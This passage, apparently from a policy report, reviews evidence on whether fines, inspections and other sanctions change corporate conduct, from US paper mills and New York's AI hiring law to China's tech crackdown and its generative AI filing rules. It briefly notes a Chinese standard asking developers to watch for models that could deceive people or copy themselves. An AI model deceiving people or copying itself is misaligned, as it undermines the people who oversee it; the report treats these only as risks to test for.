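The study's main weakness is that the mills reported their own discharges. A mill that feared a fine might have hidden its violations instead of stopping them. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing months with and without an inspector on site, and found no significant difference in reported compliance, even in the year after a fine. The comparison could miss a mill that cleaned up only for the visit, but employees who falsified reports risked prison. The result also rests on only 24 fines. A fine might seem to work because it followed a run of violations that would have ended anyway, though such runs seldom lasted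 more than three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the escalation theory, according to which most cases end with a warning. But regulators took only 44 such actions, and the study did not count phone calls and informal warnings, which the theory treats as the lowest level of enforcement.

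### Raising the maximum fine

*Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes economist Sarah Stafford's study of 8,411 facilities that produced hazardous waste. After a rule change made potential penalties 10 to 20 times larger, the probability of a violation fell by about 15 percent.

That implies each doubling of the penalty reduced violations by only 4 or 5 percent. Shimshack and Ward's figures for the size of actual fines are similar. A 1 percent larger fine was associated with 0.11 percent fewer violations, so doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7 percent. Even this may overstate the importance of size, because their calculation treats a year without fines as a year with a fine of zero, and so partly measures the effect of being fined at all.

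Stafford's study compared violations before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. It also had no data on the penalties that officials imposed. If they rarely fined anyone, a higher maximum would have had little effect. If AI developers responded as the waste producers did, New York's tenfold cut to the RAISE Act's penalty caps would increase violations by less than a fifth.

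A later study by Stafford found that serious violations fell in states that spent more on environmental programmes, but record-keeping violations rose. Shimshack warns that some firms may have continued their violations and stopped reporting them. AI incident reports carry the same risk, since a developer can improve its record by hiding incidents.

Sigman and Stafford conclude in their survey of this research, *Management of Hazardous Waste and Contaminated Land*, that the reasons firms comply with these costly rules "remain a puzzle".

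### Inspections

A regulator can also raise the chance of catching violations by inspecting more often. Shimshack's review covers many studies of what happens at a plant after an inspection.

| What researchers studied | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution from US paper mills, 1982–85 | 77 mills | Discharges fell by up to 20% in the quarter after an inspection |
| Water pollution from Canadian paper mills | 47 mills | Inspections and the threat of them cut discharges by about 28% |
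| Air pollution from US paper mills, 1979–90 | 116 mills | Compliance rose by about 10% after an inspection or an enforcement action |
| Pollution from factories in Zhenjiang, China | Not given | Inspections cut water pollutants by 0.4–1.2% and airborne particles by about 0.3% |
| Injuries at US workplaces | Not given | Inspections cut injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98 |

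Any of these effects could fade, since workplace inspections by the same agency achieved almost nothing by the 1990s. Inspections that ended in a penalty reduced injuries more than those that did not. The chance of being caught and the fine may therefore work best together, as one would expect if companies multiply one by the other.

Shimshack and Ward also found that an extra inspection reduced violations at the mills, but by much less than an extra fine. This comparison does not account for cost, and an inspection may be far cheaper than a contested penalty case. It also does not show that a regulator could do without inspectors, because the mills already received about one visit a year and the study could measure only the effect of a few more or fewer visits.

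Several of these studies measured discharges or injuries directly, so they are evidence on both meanings of "works", not only on whether companies met their legal duties. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, conclude from the wider literature that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. The paper mills discharged on average only about a third of what their permits allowed, so enforcement could change the conduct even of plants that were already complying.

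Threats can also change companies' conduct before officials impose anything. A study of 249 American power plants, also in Shimshack's review, found that plants at high risk of a federal lawsuit cut their emissions. The lawsuits had little further effect, probably because the companies had already made the changes.

### What managers remember of other companies' fines

The statistics show that companies change after a neighbouring company is punished, but not why. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) put the question to managers. They chose eight serious cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000 and telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and states. In one case, a Kentucky chemical plant had stored fuming sulphuric acid in a tank with iron pipes instead of steel ones. The pipes corroded, the acid escaped and 1,000 people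 had to leave their homes. The company paid an $850,000 penalty and spent another $650,000 on an emergency notification system.

Only 42 percent of the managers recognised the case from their own industry, although 89 percent could recall some fine against another company. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount, as did 59 percent of the managers who had heard of the case.

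Still, 63 percent said that hearing about another company's punishment had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third had bought new equipment.

These answers fit the penalty theory badly. Managers who thought detection and a fine were more likely, or who expected a larger fine, were no more likely to have acted, but those who could describe particular cases were more likely. Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a fine mostly reminds companies to check their own procedures and reassures compliant companies that their competitors are not getting away with cheating.

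The fear that penalties could lead to a plant's closure did predict action, but the link came mainly from the electroplating firms in the sample. Without them it was no longer statistically significant, so it offers only weak support for the view that companies respond most to the loss of their right to operate.

The survey is limited because managers had reason to exaggerate their diligence, nobody checked their claims, and about 70 percent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees. Still, both the survey and the mill study suggest that punishing one company changes what others do. The survey makes it less likely that the other companies change because they recalculate an expected penalty.

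Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) also interviewed managers at 35 chemical and electroplating facilities for a companion study, *Motivating Management*. They found that the general effect of years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single punishment. Managers had come to assume that breaking the rules would bring trouble. If so, a law may gain much of its force slowly, and a count of recent fines will understate what enforcement has achieved.

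### Comparing size with probability

Few studies directly compare the effects of a penalty's probability and its severity. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that crime statistics suggest probability matters more, while laboratory experiments find the opposite. The crime statistics concern individuals, who may act on impulse or give little thought to a sentence they would serve years later. Companies with legal departments should be less prone to both.

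*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports how professionals who manage compliance at businesses subject to the US Clean Water Act chose between hypothetical situations in which the size and likelihood of a fine varied. They responded equally to increases in either, as the simplest version of deterrence theory predicts for a risk-neutral company with only the fine to lose. Their own experience of penalties and their facility's attitude to the environment also influenced their choices. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what managers do when a production target is at stake, but this study comes closest to testing whether the size or likelihood of a fine changes conduct.

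*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a broader review, found less support for punishment. It combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime and grouped the methods into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the single methods, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that effect varied with the type of study.

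The evidence from the paper mills still counts despite the review, because the review averages over offences as different as fraud and pollution, and an average can hide a large effect in one of them. Schell-Busey and colleagues complain that researchers define "corporate crime" inconsistently. 3ie, an organisation that appraises research on public policy, rated confidence in the review as low in an evidence map. Braithwaite, whose enforcement pyramid the review treats favourably, praised the review's diligence in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted the limits of most of the studies available for its tests.

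The pollution studies, which have the better data, indicate that imposing fines changes conduct, including that of companies that do not pay them, while raising the amount has much less effect. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a later review that Shimshack co-wrote, finds that deterrence is important but cannot explain all the behaviour researchers observe.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

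New York City has an AI rule with a small fine and little detection. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

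The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum, so an employer can comply while using a tool that favours men.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers that found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 audit reports in total, and audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

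These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer that has posted no audit might not use such a tool, might believe its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

New York City also struggled to identify possible violations of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Among 32 companies, the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring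 law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. The Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Candidates who do not know that software has rejected them are unlikely to complain.

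If all 17 instances were real violations, the city caught about one in 17, and the expected fine for a first violation was about $30, less than any independent audit could cost. The theory of expected penalties predicts widespread violation under such a law, and the audit's findings are consistent with this.

The findings are also consistent with the rival theories. The city had no permit or contract to withhold, and it seldom escalated because it seldom found violations. Reputation offered little protection because the people at risk were rejected applicants, not the employer's customers. Since the law was weak in every respect, this case cannot show which weakness mattered most.

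However, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided hiring tools altogether because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. An expected fine of $30 can hardly explain that. These employers may have feared discrimination lawsuits based on a published audit, or assumed, like the managers in the pollution interviews, that breaking a law brings trouble. Applicants benefited only if the people who replaced the software were less biased.

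The paper mills' regulators fined about one violation in 18, so a mill was not much more likely to be fined for a violation than a New York employer was to be found out. But the mills' average fine was almost 100 times larger, and they had to record every violation in a monthly report. A mill manager knew that officials had the evidence and could use it whenever they chose, while a New York employer that posted nothing gave officials almost no evidence.

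### From paper mills to AI developers

The effect of one company's fine on others should carry over to frontier AI, and may be stronger there. Many of the managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey worked at small plants and missed news from their own industry. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so each will know within hours if a regulator fines another, and its lawyers will study the decision.

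The modest effect of extra inspections at the mills probably does not carry over to AI. The mills' regulators already received monthly measurements of a few well-understood pollutants, so they learned little from an additional visit. AI regulators have no comparable measurements, and a developer reports an incident only if its staff notice it and decide that it meets the legal definition. Better detection could therefore have a far larger effect on AI developers than it had on the mills.

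New York City's experience with Local Law 144 supports the same conclusion. SB 53 avoids one of that law's faults, because a threshold based on computing power leaves developers less room to decide that they are exempt. But developers still set their own danger thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them. An authority that reads only what developers publish could miss as much as the city did.

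The effect of company size is less clear. Gunningham and colleagues found that deterrence worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. But in the study of 116 paper mills, mills with larger parent companies responded less to inspections and more to enforcement actions than other mills did.

A $1 million cap may still be large enough to have some effect. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is the same share of revenue as a $48,000 fine for a company with $960 million. If a fine works mainly by showing that the regulator will act, even a small one could influence other developers. But a mill gained relatively little by exceeding its limit for a month, whereas a developer that skips a test may reach the market before its rivals. Evidence that the regulator will act might therefore persuade a mill manager to repair a filter without persuading a developer to delay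 a major release.

The effect also fades. The mills' response had weakened by the second year, and there are so few large AI developers that a regulator may go years without a suitable case. A two-thirds reduction would be an excellent result for river pollution but a poor one for catastrophic accidents, because even one of the remaining accidents could do immense harm. Researchers also could not measure such a reduction, because these accidents are too rare.

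### Changing the odds while the fine stays the same

Researchers can separate the effect of detection from that of the fine only if one changes and the other does not. New York City may provide such a case. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the city has promised improvements. If the city starts looking for violations itself, the chance of being caught will rise while the first fine stays at $500.

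Researchers could then search the same 391 employers again. If many more had posted audits, the higher chance of being caught would be the likely reason. If few more had, the fine would probably be too small for detection to matter. The researchers would also have to ask employers without a posted audit whether they had stopped using the software, since those that had would be complying without publishing anything.

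For frontier developers, a similar change is due in Illinois in 2028, when yearly independent audits begin under the existing caps on fines. If developers then start correcting lapses they had previously left alone, that would suggest the chance of being caught changes their conduct even when the fine is trivial. The best evidence would be corrections of lapses that auditors see but the public does not, because fear of bad publicity could explain other corrections. If developers leave those lapses alone until a legislature raises the caps, the size of the fine matters more than the pollution studies suggest.

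## What made Chinese technology companies comply between 2020 and 2023

American pollution regulators relied mainly on inspections and fines, so their cases can show the effect of fines alone. Chinese officials had many more ways to hurt a company. Between November 2020 and July 2023, in a campaign against the country's largest internet platforms, they halted a record share listing, removed apps from stores and told companies how to reorganise. They also imposed very large fines, but usually late. A fine imposed two years after a company gave way explains the concession only if the company expected the fine and thought it large enough to be worth avoiding.

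### Ant Group

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, runs the payment app Alipay and had built large lending, insurance and investment businesses around it. Its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 at a valuation of roughly $310 billion, which McGregor (2020) described as the largest listing ever. In October, its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives to a regulatory talk, and on 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the talk and a change in the regulatory environment, but no violation.

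On 26 December 2020 four financial regulators made five demands of Ant, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* (2020), including that it get a licence for its credit-reporting business and set up a financial holding company with adequate capital. Ant promised to set up a "rectification" group and do everything the regulators required, DW reported. By 12 April 2021 it had a plan to turn the whole group into a financial holding company, according to the notices translated in Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021). In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from 53.46 percent to 6.208 percent. Six days later a central bank official said that Ant and 13 other platforms had "basically completed" their rectification, according to Global Times' *Rectification of financial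 businesses of 14 platforms including Ant Group basically completed* (2023).

Regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) on 7 July 2023, almost six months after that. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that the central bank also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, its mutual aid platform. Ant had already closed it in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023).

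Ant is unlikely to have cooperated for two and a half years mainly to keep its fine small, as the penalty explanation might suggest. TechCentral's *Investors bet China's tech crackdown is over* (2023) reports that after the fine, Ant offered to buy back shares at a valuation 75 percent below that of the abandoned listing. That implies a loss of about $230 billion, and the fine was 0.4 percent of it. Ant had far more reason to cooperate in the hope of reviving its listing, or at least of staying in business.

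### Alibaba

A fine more plausibly changed Alibaba's conduct. On 24 December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, began investigating the company for making merchants "choose one of two" by selling either on its shopping sites or through rivals. Merchants who did both could have their goods pushed far down in Alibaba's search results. On 10 April 2021 SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop and fined it 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The decision, translated in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, set the fine at 4 percent of the company's 2019 sales in China. The law allowed up to 10 percent, according to the South China Morning Post, but Caixin (2021) reported that the fine was three times the previous Chinese antitrust record.

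The order and the fine came on the same day, so the dates alone cannot show which ended the practice. Alibaba had already stopped resisting. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2021), it waived its right to a hearing, accepted the decision within hours, and said it had cooperated with the investigation, assessed itself and improved its internal systems. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* notes that Alibaba's executives also said neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect its e-commerce business. If they were right, obeying cost Alibaba little, and even a modest threat would have been enough to make it comply.

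SAMR attached 16 points of administrative guidance to its decision against Alibaba, many of them unrelated to exclusivity. They covered search algorithms, merger filings, merchants' complaints and access for rival services. Alibaba had to submit a plan within three weeks and report on its compliance every year for three years.

Alibaba was slow to follow at least one part of the guidance, which told it to open its platforms to other companies' services. The most obvious candidate was WeChat Pay, its rival Tencent's payment service. Alibaba opened some minor platforms, but its main shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, still blocked WeChat Pay years later. China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* (2024) says progress was slow until late 2023, when a weak economy put pressure on the technology companies. Alibaba therefore obeyed the specific order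 that came with a fine faster than this general request, which had no fine attached. This is some evidence for the penalty explanation, although the request was also vaguer and probably more costly to meet.

### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. It had reportedly ignored official warnings to wait, according to Webster's *Translation* (2022) of the later penalty documents. Two days after the listing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a security review. On 4 July it ordered Didi to stop registering new users, according to China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China's Cybersecurity Regulators?* App stores removed the company's 26 apps that month.

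Informal pressure had failed in June 2021, when Didi had a lot to gain from listing, but losing its apps was more effective. Reuters reported that Didi decided in December 2021 to leave the New York exchange under pressure from regulators. In a May 2022 filing quoted by PYMNTS, Didi told shareholders that it could not complete the review or apply to get its apps back unless it delisted. On 23 May, about 96 percent of them voted to delist.

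The CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) on 21 July 2022 and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The decision concerned personal data, such as screenshots from users' phones and passengers' facial recognition data. It did not punish Didi for listing abroad, so Didi could not have avoided the fine by leaving an American exchange. Delisting makes more sense as a condition for getting the apps back. Didi announced on 16 January 2023 that it could register users again, and the apps began returning to the stores that month.

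The fine may have had more influence on how Didi handled data. The CAC accused the company of "feigning compliance" and said that its violations had continued for seven years, up to the day of the decision. If so, a year without new users had not ended them. But Didi had said in May that it had already made corrections. IAPP's *Chinese ride-hailing app nearing privacy compliance* (2022) summarises a June report by the South China Morning Post that described the company as finishing its privacy changes. Didi had a reason to exaggerate its progress, and the CAC, which was justifying a near-maximum fine, had a reason to minimise it.

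### The fine compared with the rest of the loss

| | Ant Group | Alibaba | Didi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First measure** | Listing halted, November 2020 | Investigation opened, December 2020 | Apps removed, July 2021 |
| **Concessions before the fine** | Restructuring plan, closure of Xianghubao, Ma's loss of control | Cooperation, waiver of hearing | Delisting, at least some privacy changes |
| **Fine** | $984 million, July 2023 | $2.8 billion, April 2021 | $1.2 billion, July 2022 |
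| **Estimated loss in value** | About $230 billion | About $66 billion at first, $154 billion over the whole investigation | About $73 billion by May 2022 |
| **Fine as a share of the loss** | 0.4% | 4.2% or 1.8% | 1.6% |

The Didi figures are based on the fall in its value from about $80 billion around the time of its listing to $7.2 billion in May 2022, as reported in Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod*. Alibaba's percentages come from *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025), and the dollar losses are calculated from them.

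Some of these losses came from a general fall in Chinese internet shares rather than from sanctions. One index of those shares lost 52.2 percent between February 2021 and March 2022. If Didi had fallen only by that proportion, it would still have been worth about $38 billion. The further $31 billion it lost is about 26 times the fine. Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023) reports that Didi's share of the ride-hailing market also fell from 90 percent to 70 percent, which a general fall in share prices cannot explain.

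Compliance itself also caused some of the companies' lost value. Ant became less valuable partly because a financial holding company has to keep more capital, and Alibaba partly because it gave up a practice that kept merchants away from its rivals. A company would have avoided those losses by resisting, so they were reasons not to comply. Only the threat of the remaining losses could have pushed the companies to comply, and nobody can separate the two kinds of loss precisely.

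### How investors reacted

In an event study, Khoo and colleagues found that Alibaba's shares fell 8 to 18 percent more than expected when SAMR announced the investigation, depending on the exchange and the method of measurement. When SAMR announced the fine, the shares rose by up to 7.3 percent in Hong Kong and 9.19 percent in New York.

The largest fine investors could have feared, 10 percent of Alibaba's Chinese sales, would have come to about $7 billion, roughly a tenth of the initial loss. Khoo and colleagues think investors imagined much worse outcomes because Chinese law gives officials little guidance on setting penalties and politics may influence the decision. The fine Alibaba then received ended this uncertainty.

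Outside China, fines are also small relative to losses. Earlier studies put the fine at 16 percent of the loss in European antitrust cases and 13 percent in American ones. At the European ratio, Alibaba's fine would have accompanied a loss of about $17 billion rather than $66 billion. The gap roughly indicates how much investors feared from Chinese officials beyond the usual legal costs, bad publicity and changes to the business.

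Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found similar results with more companies in *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, an event study of Chinese and American internet platforms from 2010 to 2022. Chinese companies lost value when an investigation began and gained when it ended, while European and American enforcement had only minor effects on American platforms. The researchers attribute the difference to how long enforcement takes and how uncertain it is. Chinese platforms' shares also reacted more strongly to antitrust legislation, which the researchers think suggests that investors believe Chinese officials have more discretion.

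Both studies have a timing problem. The regulators made their demands of Ant two days after the Alibaba investigation began, and announced Ant's restructuring plan two days after Alibaba's fine. Alibaba's investors cared about Ant, its financial affiliate, so Alibaba's share price on those days probably reflected both cases.

Share prices also measure what investors expect, not what a company does. *The Antitrust Crackdown on Big Tech*, another event study, recommends that governments prioritize monetary penalties because of their "financial efficacy", but a fine can hurt shareholders without changing how the company treats merchants. Khoo and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct. They built a "synthetic Alibaba" from similar companies and estimated that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7 to 9 percent. This suggests that Alibaba gave up something valuable, despite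 its executives' assurances. But the campaign may have affected the comparison companies too, and Alibaba was already losing market share before the campaign began.

The evidence on investment is weaker. Zhao writes in *Regulating big tech in China* that the scrutiny reduced companies' incentive to invest, but supports this with share prices rather than figures for investment or new start-ups. Start-ups could have suffered because investors feared another crackdown, or benefited because large platforms could no longer shut them out.

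### Platforms that promised to correct themselves

Officials also tried to change the conduct of companies they had not fined. In November 2020 they summoned 27 internet companies, including Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan, and told them to correct monopolistic practices, according to a timeline in the South China Morning Post. The meeting apparently did not resolve SAMR's concerns, because it opened formal cases against Alibaba in December and Meituan in April 2021.

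On 13 April 2021, three days after Alibaba's fine, officials summoned 34 platforms, told them to examine and correct their own conduct, promised follow-up inspections, and said Alibaba's case should serve as a warning. By the end of the year, "choose one of two" had largely stopped across the sector, according to the National Anti-Monopoly Bureau's *Annual Report on China's Antitrust Enforcement (2021)*. However, the bureau was assessing its own work, and in the meantime SAMR had also fined Meituan 3.44 billion yuan and made it refund 1.29 billion yuan in exclusivity deposits.

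If the bureau is right, punishing one company changed the conduct of many, as it had among American paper mills. Investors seem to have expected this. Huang and colleagues found that shares of other leading platforms with similar exclusivity practices fell when an investigation ended. But the platforms had seen Alibaba lose tens of billions of dollars on top of its fine, so they may have feared the investigation more than the fine.

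Merger filings are a better test of whether small fines work. In 2021 officials penalised 107 mergers that companies had completed unlawfully, mostly without notifying regulators. The fines averaged only about 676,000 yuan (roughly $105,000), yet the bureau reports that platforms became markedly more willing to file. Officials had followed up more than a thousand leads, so companies were more likely to be caught, but even a certain fine of that size would hardly matter to a large platform like Alibaba. Companies had more reason to fear losing the deal itself. That year officials blocked a merger of two game-streaming services, Huya and Douyu, and made Tencent give up exclusive music rights after an unreported acquisition.

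The national totals only weakly support the bureau's claim about platforms. Merger filings across all industries rose by 58.5 percent in 2021, but the number of completed reviews rose almost as fast for deals between foreign companies (55 percent) as for deals between Chinese ones (59 percent). Much of the increase was therefore probably due to companies making more deals that year.

### What the fines were for

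Many observers took the fines as a sign that a case was closing. *Didi Fined Over $1 Billion for Violating Cybersecurity Law* (Sun, 2022) suggested that Didi's penalty might signal a return to normal operations. When regulators fined Ant, they also announced a shift from special rectification to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023), and shares in Alibaba and Tencent rose on the next trading day. On this reading, other measures had already produced a settlement by the time regulators issued a fine. Fines were an unreliable signal, though, since Didi could not register new users for another six months after its penalty.

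Others saw real punishment under a stronger law. Didi's fine was more than 4 percent of its annual revenue, close to the 5 percent maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). It was the largest data-protection fine anywhere at the time, according to Mayer Brown's *The CAC is Coming* (2022), and the CAC said it wanted each case to warn other companies. Such a fine could well influence how much data companies later decide to collect. But the law took effect only in November 2021, four months after Didi's apps were removed from app stores, so Didi could not have weighed that maximum when it chose to list in New York.

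One political interpretation is that companies complied to show loyalty. Alibaba said its fine reflected regulators' "thoughtful and normative expectations" for the industry, and Ant promised to fit its growth into the "national strategic context", echoing the language of the officials who had summoned it. The central bank justified its demands by citing Communist Party guidelines. Loyalty may explain why neither company fought in public and why a founder who had criticised regulators gave up control. It explains less well why Didi listed against official wishes on the eve of the Party's centenary, or why Alibaba kept WeChat Pay off its main sites for so long. The companies seem to have shown loyalty mainly when officials were about to decide something important to them.

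### After the campaign

By early 2023 the government wanted growth. *China allows Didi to resume signing up new users* described regulators as easing their grip on technology companies to help the economy, and local governments were offering platforms their support. Zhang's theory predicts this swing from crackdown to laxity.

Some concessions were hard to reverse. Didi could not easily return to New York, Ma no longer controlled Ant, and Xianghubao was gone. Alibaba could have gone back to pressing merchants for exclusivity, but SAMR said in August 2024 that the company had stopped the practice and improved its services for shoppers (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). The finding is consistent with lasting compliance, but Alibaba had been filing annual reports throughout the three-year period, and Beijing was eager to show support for private business at the time of the finding.

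The way the campaign ended may also weaken the next threat. A company is more likely to comply if it expects relief in return. Didi waited almost eight months for relief after its shareholders voted to delist, and Reuters quoted a person who said the case was "not high on the agenda" of China's leaders. Ant completed its restructuring without getting its listing back. Other companies could conclude that they should avoid angering officials in the first place, or that cooperating after a crackdown has begun isn't worthwhile.

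### Records that could separate the causes

Merchants' sales records could show when Alibaba's conduct changed. If many merchants began selling on rival platforms between 24 December 2020 and 10 April 2021, the investigation had already loosened Alibaba's hold on them. If they began only after 10 April, the order or the fine caused the change. The same records for platforms that officials summoned but never fined would show the effect of a warning alone.

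For Didi, researchers could compare archived versions of its app to see when it stopped asking for data it did not need. A change between July 2021 and July 2022 would suggest that Didi acted because its apps had been removed from app stores, although the data laws that took effect in autumn 2021 are another possible cause. A change only after the July 2022 fine would support the CAC's account. The comparison would also show whether passengers' data became safer, which cannot be learned from the delisting or the payment of the fine.

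Alibaba's conduct since its three years of supervision ended may be the most informative evidence. The law still allows a fine of up to 10 percent of sales, so if forced exclusivity returned while officials were focused elsewhere, the threat of a fine would seem a poor explanation for why it disappeared in 2021.

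## What China's enforcement of its AI rules obtains

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a month after regulators fined Ant and eased their campaign against the big platforms. The CAC, the internet regulator that had kept Didi out of the app stores, became the gatekeeper for public AI services. Companies now do much of what it asks, apparently with little need for large fines, but only some of its demands are about safety.

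### How a service completes its filing

A company must complete filing if it offers its own model to the public and the service could influence public opinion. If its app only calls another company's filed model, it needs registration, a lighter procedure. Both go through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to the CAC's latest bulletin, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Many products need a second filing. In *China Trends and Developments* (2026), Yin, Deng and colleagues, lawyers at Fangda Partners, give the example of a product that combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms, which the company must file separately with the central CAC.

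The company then discloses the core of its system to officials. According to Yin and colleagues, this includes its risk management, data protection, human oversight and content moderation, as well as its tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The tests mostly concern the content of the model's responses. Under a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of those questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from a list it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those sampled from a list it should answer. The first group of risks concerned "core socialist values" and included inciting subversion and promoting violence. The committee also told developers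 to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

The provincial office reviews the application and the national CAC completes the filing, so officials at either level can delay it. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the average filing in Beijing took two months by February 2026, after officials began guiding applicants individually. Yin and colleagues say that officials are more cautious about products that rely on foreign services, which lie outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack controls on sensitive content, but this caution does not amount to a ban. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed filing, according to the law firm newsletter Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*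 (2026).

Once a service is running, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Officials may take down a service that never filed, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content. In 2025, officials in Shanghai suspended several services that had skipped the required security assessment and then generated pornographic and violent material, as Li describes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

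A fine alone would give companies little reason to wait for approval before launching. A service that would earn $100 million a year loses about $17 million in revenue by waiting two months, roughly twelve times the largest fine under the Cybersecurity Law. Removal from the app stores is a better deterrent because it ends the income from an early launch.

### A register that doubled in a year

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered. A year earlier the totals were 611 and 306, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. Growth was already fast in 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 of the 748 services listed at the end of 2025 had completed their filing that year.

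These numbers fit Zhang's view that Chinese officials do not want to slow the AI industry. But the bulletins count only the services that succeeded, and leave out those that officials refused or whose developers gave up, so they do not show that filing is a formality. A demanding test can also have a high pass rate if applicants know what officials want and prepare for it. Whether or not filing is demanding, a developer has little reason to spend money on the part of its application that covers dangerous capabilities if officials will never refuse it on those grounds.

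### Labels, app stores and ByteDance

On 25 November 2025, less than three months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC announced action against a batch of apps that had broken them. According to Bird & Bird, some services put no visible label on generated content or left it off exported files, while others omitted the required metadata or put it in the wrong place. The firm also lists distribution platforms that failed to check for metadata or gave users no way to declare that a post was synthetic. Officials summoned the operators, set deadlines for correction and removed apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* also reports warnings.

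Shanghai's officials reported the results of their own campaign a day earlier. They had local app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI unlawfully, and they re-inspected 26 websites previously told to take down certain functions. Three websites that refused to correct their faults were the first in the city penalized under the generative AI measures. Officials did not punish five first-time offenders, but told them to remove the offending functions and helped them with filing. Some of the five had skipped a security assessment, and some offered to ghostwrite academic papers.

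Officials helped newcomers, checked on companies they had already corrected and punished those that refused to comply. This is close to the enforcement pyramid. If the three penalised websites were among the 26 re-inspected, the other 23 had complied without a formal penalty.

In the best-known case, the CAC said on 28 April 2026 that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character-chat app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina in English). Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local officials summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". The officials did not name these people, and Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

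Unlike a corporate fine, these penalties fall on managers personally. But an unpublished penalty can deter managers at other companies only if they hear about it privately.

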